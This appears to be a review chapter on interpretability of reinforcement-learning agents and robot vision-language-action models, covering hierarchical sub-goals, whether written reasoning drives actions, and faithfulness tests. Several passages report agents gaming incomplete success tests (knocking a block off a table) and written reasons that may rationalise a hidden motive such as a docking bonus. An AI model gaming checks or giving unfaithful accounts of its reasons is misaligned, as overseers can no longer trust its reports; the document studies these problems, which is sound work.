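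SDRL reached the maximum of 400 points in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge after about 1.5 million game steps. Its final plan had seven sub-tasks, which took the character down the ladders to the key, back the same way and on to the door. h-DQN, which uses objects as sub-goals, could not reliably score 400 after 2.5 million steps. However, SDRL had a considerable head start because an expert had already specified how the locations and the key were related.

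*Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) also combines a planner with a learned low-level policy, here to control a simulated robot arm. It describes sub-goals with predicates, which are true-or-false statements about objects. For a red and a green block, the five predicates are that the blocks are close together, that red is above green, that green is above red, that the arm is holding red, and that the arm is holding green. The low-level policy receives a reward when the predicates' current values match those in the sub-goal, so nobody has to write a separate reward function for each behaviour.

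The table compares this agent with two single-level agents, one with predicate goals and one with exact block positions as goals. Each figure is the average success rate over three training runs.

| Task | Planner with predicate sub-goals | Single level, predicate goals | Single level, position goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move two blocks together | 95% | 10% | 5% |
| Move two blocks apart | 100% | 80% | 10% |
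| Swap two stacked blocks | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Put four blocks in a bin | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The plan for the last task has eight sub-goals, a "pick" and a "put" for each block. Prakash and colleagues point out that a person could edit such a plan or take over some of its steps, but they left testing with people for future work.

### When the label and the behaviour differ

A label such as "get the key" describes what the designers wanted, but the policy for that sub-goal has learned whatever earned reward in training, which may be something else.

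One cause is an incomplete test of success. The single-level agent with predicate goals moved two blocks apart in 80% of episodes, but did so by knocking one off the table. This passed the test because a block on the floor is no longer close to the other block, and none of the five predicates requires both blocks to stay on the table. SDRL's perception program could cause a similar problem outside its game. It can test whether the character has the key by checking whether their outlines overlap on the screen, which works because the character picks up the key by touching it. A delivery robot trained with this test could learn to hold its gripper in front of a parcel without grasping it.

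An agent can also fail to learn what a word means if its training situations are too simple. Shu and colleagues trained a single-level agent and a hierarchical agent on "Get" tasks in rooms that contained only the target block. An agent in such a room can ignore the colour in "Get blue" and still succeed, and both agents succeeded almost every time. When the rooms also contained blocks of other colours, the single-level agent's success rate fell to 29%. The hierarchical agent still succeeded 94% of the time because it could pass the colour on to its earlier "Find" policy, which had already learned to tell colours apart.

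In another test, they removed the wall between two small rooms to make one large room:

| Task | Hierarchical, small room | Hierarchical, large room | Single level, small room | Single level, large room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 99.5% | 72.3% | 98.0% | 51.5% |
| Get | 97.0% | 64.8% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| Put | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stack | 95.5% | 61.3% | – | – |

The hierarchical agent lost less because it could repeat an instruction until it worked. "Find blue" still failed more than a quarter of the time, although the plan looked the same in both rooms.

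An agent can lose a skill while the skill's label remains. In SDRL, the success rate for the sub-task of going from the lower right ladder to the left of the skull reached 90% during training and soon fell back to 0. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the instability of the Deep Q-Network. Engineers should therefore display a recent success rate beside each label, measured in conditions like those the agent now works in.

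### Robots that write a plan before they act

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Some of these models first write a few sentences about the scene and what to do next. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one of these on simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. On familiar tasks, its written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that did not follow them. For example, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the arm reaches for the cream cheese.

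They reduced the mismatch by having the model propose several movement sequences for each step of its plan. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence, a second model compares the results with the written step, and the robot carries out the best match. The plan therefore affects which movements the robot makes. This method raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. They also extended the benchmark with reworded instructions, changed scenes and new combinations of learned skills. On the new combinations, the method outperformed earlier ones by up to 15%.

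Without such a selection step, the written text may have little effect. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning before every ten movements. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes several times and changed only the reasoning.

| Reasoning given to the model | Task success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
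| Its own, with claims about what it is holding reversed | 87% |
| Its own, with object names changed | 87% |
| Its own, with claims about positions reversed | 88% |
| Its own, with the intended action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences from the first row was significant, though 100 episodes are too few to rule out effects of up to about 10 percentage points. Editing the text changed the gripper's commands in 19% to 27% of cases, but the changes did not follow the meaning of the edits. Gibberish altered more commands than reversing the intended action did.

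In a larger set of 1,509 episodes, the researchers checked every statement that the robot was about to grasp or release something. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since the arm could still have been on its way to the object, but this explanation fits the opposite movements less well.

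Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, responded differently when the researchers replaced its reasoning. In one scene it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow, but it planned to drive on because the light for going straight was green. When given reasoning that mentioned the arrow, it planned to slow towards a stop. The researchers also built a program that predicts whether partly written reasoning will turn out correct and, if not, steers it towards better wording. On 300 difficult driving clips, this cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same program raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about what it was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the model's task success stayed at about 78%.

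### Two results for the same robot model

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, also edited DeepThinkVLA's reasoning but found a large effect. They used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the camera image doesn't reveal which task the robot should do. They replaced each object name in the reasoning with another, which turned "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes for each combination of instruction and reasoning.

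| Instruction | Reasoning | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | What the model writes from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | What the model writes from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the robot receives the same wrong instruction in both. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points and helped in all ten tasks. Replacing the written text changed the success rate, so the text did not merely describe decisions that the model made from the image. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it remained 38 points short. The wrong instruction probably still had a strong influence, although they note that the conflict between the two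 texts, or the way they inserted the reasoning, could also have lowered the result.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if the reasoning text matters mainly when it supplies information the other inputs lack. Karnik and colleagues always left the correct instruction in place, so the model's input still included the goal even when the reasoning was gibberish. Trinh and colleagues found that swapping objects in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in three other groups of LIBERO tasks, where the scene or the instruction determines more of the goal. An experiment with 100 episodes could easily miss an effect of that size. The studies also edited the reasoning differently, and consistently changing every object name may be more disruptive than reversing one kind of claim.

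### Changing the scene instead of the text

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They give a strict definition of the second kind for a driving model that writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃) before it outputs a path *a*. Each stage may depend only on the one before it:

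p(a, z₁, z₂, z₃ | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

If someone overwrote "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever the camera image *o* showed.

Foutter and colleagues rewarded consistency between the stages because training a model directly for this property is impractical. On German roads, 61.4% of outputs passed all their consistency checks, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to predict accurate paths. They acknowledge that consistent text can still be a rationalisation, because the model could compute the path from the image and write text to match.

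They then edited hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists into 66 driving scenes and checked whether the text and the path both responded appropriately. Both did in about five scenes (7.6%) for their model and about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5, so the 1.6-fold improvement they report is a difference of about two scenes. In one scene, a model trained only on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up.

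Further training can also change how well a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour. On the German roads, Foutter and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed only in the reward used in their last stage of training, and the share of outputs that passed all the consistency checks ranged from 25.0% to 61.4%.

### What the low level receives

The inputs to the part that outputs the movements determine how easily information can bypass the words.

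| Agent | Inputs to the part that chooses movements |
|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues' older policies | Image and two-word instruction |
| Jiang and colleagues' low level | Scene and instruction |
| DeepThinkVLA | Images, original task and written reasoning |
| Foutter and colleagues' strict definition | The last reasoning step only |

In the Minecraft agent, an older policy that receives the instruction "Find red" can't see the overall task. If that task is "Stack blue", the older policy can't correct the mistaken instruction. DeepThinkVLA, by contrast, can use the original task when it generates movements, whatever its reasoning says. The Minecraft agent's two-word instructions also leave much less room than free text for the kind of leakage found in concept bottlenecks.

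However, both kinds of agent still receive the image. The single-level agent trained with one block per room also received the colour word, but learned to ignore it because the image always showed where to go. The Minecraft agent can also bypass instructions through its switch, since a policy that acts directly uses the overall task and gives no instruction.

Suppose an engineer changes the delivery robot's sub-goal from "go to the charger" to "go to the customer". If the low-level policy receives only the image and the sub-goal, it will probably drive to the customer, unless it always drove to the charger in training when the battery gauge was low. If the robot is a single model that also receives the original task, it may ignore the edit.

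The robot might also write "the battery is low, so I will charge first", but a robot that had learned to collect an oversized docking bonus could write the same sentence. The engineer would have a better chance of noticing this motive with a symbolic planner, because docking itself would probably have an unusually high value in the plan.

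## Testing whether the readable part determines the action

A robot's written reason for charging may not be why it charges, and a named concept, a reward bar or a displayed sub-goal may not determine an agent's action either. Researchers have three main ways to check. They can change the readable part and see whether the action changes, remove it and measure how much worse the agent does, or compare the explanation with an answer they already know to be correct.

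### What each test can prove

**Changing the quantity** is the most direct test. For example, an engineer can overwrite the robot's "battery low" concept and see whether the action changes. If it does, the quantity affected that choice. If it doesn't, the quantity may still affect the action in other situations, so the engineer should repeat the test in many of them and report how often the action changes, as Pravetz did with Prism.

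The change also must not accidentally alter other things that matter. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls an intervention that does this "fat-hand". Driving the robot around to drain its battery, for example, would also change its position. Painting over the gauge in the camera image avoids this but produces an image the robot would never normally see.

**Removing the quantity** shows how far performance drops without it. To compare explanations, researchers disturb the inputs each one ranks as most critical, using the same number for each. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting drop in performance a fidelity score. Suppose the robot normally earns 100 points a day. If disturbing one explanation's top ten inputs reduces that to 60, and disturbing another's top ten reduces it to 85, the scores are 40 and 15. If disturbing ten random inputs lowers the total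 by 12 points, the second explanation is hardly better than chance.

A low score doesn't prove that an input is unused. If the time of day is correlated with the robot's battery level, a network that uses both may do nearly as well when either one is removed. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show why the robot charged at one junction.

**Comparing an explanation with a known answer** can show that the explanation is correct. This requires a problem that researchers built themselves or one small enough for them to calculate the answer, as in Cliffworld. Success may therefore not carry over to a robot in a real corridor. The known answer may also cover only part of the explanation, such as the size of a reward bar but not what the bar is based on.

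Researchers can disagree about the result even when they choose the same kind of test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) splits each measure of faithfulness into a set of comparisons, a way of assessing each comparison and a rule for combining the results. Different choices for these parts can change how the same explanations rank. Suppose two explanations predict how a change in battery level will affect the robot's Q-values at ten junctions. The first is wrong by 0.1 every time, while the second is right nine times and wrong by 0.6 once. The second has the lower average error (0.06 against 0.10) but the larger maximum error (0.6 against 0.1).

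### Why a correct prediction proves less

An explanation can predict an agent's actions without using the same information as the agent. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race because the simple model did. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS does not use race.

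An engineer could misunderstand the delivery robot in the same way. If its battery runs down during the day, the rule "it charges after three o'clock" might predict nearly all its charging stops, even though the robot uses only the battery gauge to decide. To find out whether the robot uses the time or the gauge, the engineer needs a case where they predict different actions, such as a full battery at four o'clock.

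*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an evaluator treats an explanation as a hypothesis about the agent and uses it to predict what the agent will do in edited situations that the explanation did not cover. This is a stricter test than predicting familiar behaviour. However, the tests are based on each explanation's own claims, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests. The benchmark therefore scores informativeness separately.

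People's predictions are even harder to interpret. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the next action may be easy to guess and reveals little about a task with hundreds or thousands of actions. They suggest other questions, such as what goal the agent is pursuing or what would have to change for it to act differently. To answer the second question, a person must predict the result of an intervention, which researchers can check by running the agent.

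User satisfaction is even weaker evidence that the readable part determines the action, because it measures an opinion. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, the more confident participants were in answers based on a description of the agent's next action, the less accurate those answers were. When participants used saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, warns that relying too much on human judgement can reward persuasive explanations.

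### The case for readable design

Rudin argues that an explanation fitted to an unreadable model can't be completely faithful. If it reproduced everything the model computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are. Engineers also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

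Rudin disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which significantly improved the predictions. In criminal justice, a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS.

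These examples involve tables of meaningful facts, which an agent that receives only images doesn't have. Rudin's first argument shows that an explanation must leave something out, but an incomplete statement can still be true. For example, "With a fuller battery, the robot would have delivered" omits almost everything about the network but may be right. The argument also favours fully readable models, whereas each of the four designs for deep agents keeps a network that nobody can follow.

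The evidence on saliency maps bears more directly on agents. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on these maps. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. The researchers then tested three such explanations, using versions of two Atari games in which they could change the game's state instead of editing pixels. The games were Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and Amidar, in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies.

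| Explanation suggested by the map | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at a tunnel through the bricks | Move the tunnel sideways | The strength of the highlighting depended on the tunnel's location |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | Rewards fell by different amounts, but the maps stayed similar |
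| The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or further away | The highlighting hardly changed |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. In the second test, the map correctly highlighted the score, since altering the score harmed the agent's performance, but it didn't show how the agent used the score. The study covers only two games and one training algorithm, so it can't show how often saliency maps mislead people in general. It also doesn't discredit every analysis of a trained network, because the researchers learned about ordinary, unreadable agents by intervening on their games, without redesigning the agents.

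### The case for analysing trained networks

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should make more use of "direct" methods, which explain the trained network itself instead of replacing it with a simpler imitation. Rudin's objection to a second, inaccurate model therefore applies less to these methods.

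In activation steering, researchers add a chosen pattern to the numbers inside a network and observe how its behaviour changes. Poupart and colleagues cite work that used this method to make an agent favour different goals. Suppose an engineer finds a pattern in the delivery robot's network that tracks the battery level, and changing it makes the robot deliver. Like overwriting a named concept, this test shows that the pattern influences the action, but it doesn't show that all information about the battery passes through the pattern, which a bottleneck can guarantee.

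The main argument Poupart and colleagues make for direct methods is scale. Designers would have to build readable parts into teams of agents and large pre-trained world models, and the researchers argue that the rigid structure often reduces performance. It can also miss behaviour that nobody planned. Delivery robots might learn to take turns at a charger, for example, without having a concept or reward bar for taking turns. Direct methods also work on the many existing agents that their owners may be unable to rebuild, because an engineer can analyse an agent during or after training without changing its structure.

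Poupart and colleagues accept that these methods can produce convincing illusions, that many of their measures predict little, and that researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare them with. Their paper reports no experiments, so its claim about performance needs support from elsewhere. Prism's collapse in Breakout supports the claim, but SCoBots mostly matched or beat pixel-based agents, which is evidence against a general rule.

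### Fitting a causal summary to an existing policy

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, developed a post-hoc method that uses interventions from the start. It asks what makes a trained policy succeed or fail. The program runs the policy many times and adds a small random shift to every action. It then compresses each run into two numbers, the total reward Y and a single cause Z:

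Y = αZ + noise

One learned function, τ, computes Z from the states and actions in the run. Another, ω, converts the shifts into a change in Z. Training adjusts both so that the two-variable model responds to the shifts as the real agent and its environment do.

Suppose driving one metre per second faster raises the delivery robot's total reward by 2 in a corridor and lowers it by 1 on a ramp. With α = 1, ω should give the two shifts weights of 2 and −1. If the program adds 0.1 to the speed in the corridor and subtracts 0.1 on the ramp, it should predict a gain of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. To keep τ readable, the researchers make it a sum of separate contributions from each variable at each time step. A heat map can then show which values raise or lower Z, and when.

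Kekić and colleagues prove that if an exact summary of this kind exists, it is unique apart from the scale and zero point of Z, provided the system meets certain conditions. Their method recovered the known solutions of ten artificial systems almost perfectly. However, they had chosen systems for which an exact summary exists, and they used general neural networks for τ and ω instead of the readable sums.

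The method found faults in two agents trained to swing a pendulum upright, which the average reward would not reveal. One agent did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. The other let the pendulum tip over at the top and had to swing it all the way round again. The summary indicated that a more negative torque would help, and the recorded runs confirmed the problem.

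The researchers also studied a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. Their heat maps linked low rewards to swinging forward too early and to balls that travelled towards the outside edge of the table. Of 400 missed balls, more passed the racket on its outer side than on its inner side, which fits the second finding. This evidence is useful for improving the robot, but it explains changes in reward, not what the policy responds to. The heat maps play no part in choosing actions, and neither do the causal models that Madumal and colleagues fit beside a policy. Small shifts suit continuous actions such as torque. For a discrete choice, such as whether to charge or deliver, the researchers suggest disturbing the numbers from which the policy draws its action.

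### How much testing researchers do

Of the 238 papers counted by Saulières, only 55 compare their explanations with another method's and 55 include a user study, so more than half do neither. The survey gives no count of papers that check their explanations against a known correct answer, or of papers that don't test them at all.

User studies appear to be much rarer across explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found that 128 (0.7%) included some form of human evaluation. The search used keywords and covered a far wider literature, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 23% in Saulières's survey.

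Qing and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on how to measure explainability, and the existing benchmarks test different things:

- *XRL-Bench* has five measures of fidelity and stability. According to Saulières, it is for methods that rate the importance of inputs.
- *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* has 41 scenarios, divided almost equally among questions about why an agent acted, what it would do in another situation, what would change its action and what it plans to do.
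- A set of three tasks in StarCraft II, which Saulières also lists, is for comparing different kinds of explanation.

Few studies directly compare readable designs with post-hoc methods. The Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues comes close, because people judged the same four goals with each explanation. One explanation split expected rewards by time step, a form of readable design, and the others were post-hoc. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions per explanation.

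| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants with at least three of four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of similar moments from training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Expected rewards by time step | 34.9% | 9 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

If participants had guessed, the last column would show about five of them, so the saliency maps were no better than chance and the expected rewards were only slightly better. A post-hoc method did clearly best, but the task was to recognise a goal, and people can recognise behaviour in a video without knowing how the network works.

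A different task, Pong, gave the opposite result. The readable SCoBot tree showed that the agent was following its opponent's paddle, while the saliency maps of ordinary agents looked sensible and did not show the same fault. This is one fault in one game, and the researchers who reported it had designed the SCoBots. A fairer test would give engineers agents with planted faults, some with a readable part and some without, then count the faults they find and measure how much reward the agents lose by having the readable part.

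### What the explanation is for

Such experiments could show how much performance a design loses and which faults people find by using it. How much certainty an explanation should provide depends on its use, so experiments can't determine that.

An explanation can be useful for debugging even if it is sometimes wrong. An engineer who suspects that the robot is reacting to the charger's green light can cover the light and watch the robot, so a false lead wastes little time. A saliency map or causal summary may be good enough to suggest what to test. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey in which organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting.

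An auditor may need to know that a forbidden fact could not have affected a decision. Tests on an ordinary network can fail to find an effect, but they can't easily rule one out in every situation. A bottleneck can rule out an effect if the information is absent from everything that passes through it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes Rudin's proposal to forbid unreadable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, unless the operator can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. Whether the operator should carry that burden of proof is a policy question, and the answer could reasonably differ for a parole decision and a robot's charging stop.

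Someone who works beside the robot may only need to know where it is going next. For this use, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well people and agents complete a task together and how often they get in each other's way. An explanation could do well on both measures without being faithful, since a colleague can plan around a charging stop whatever caused it. Most colleagues can't edit the robot's concepts or look inside its network, so if they are also going to rely on its stated reasons, someone who can has to test those reasons first.
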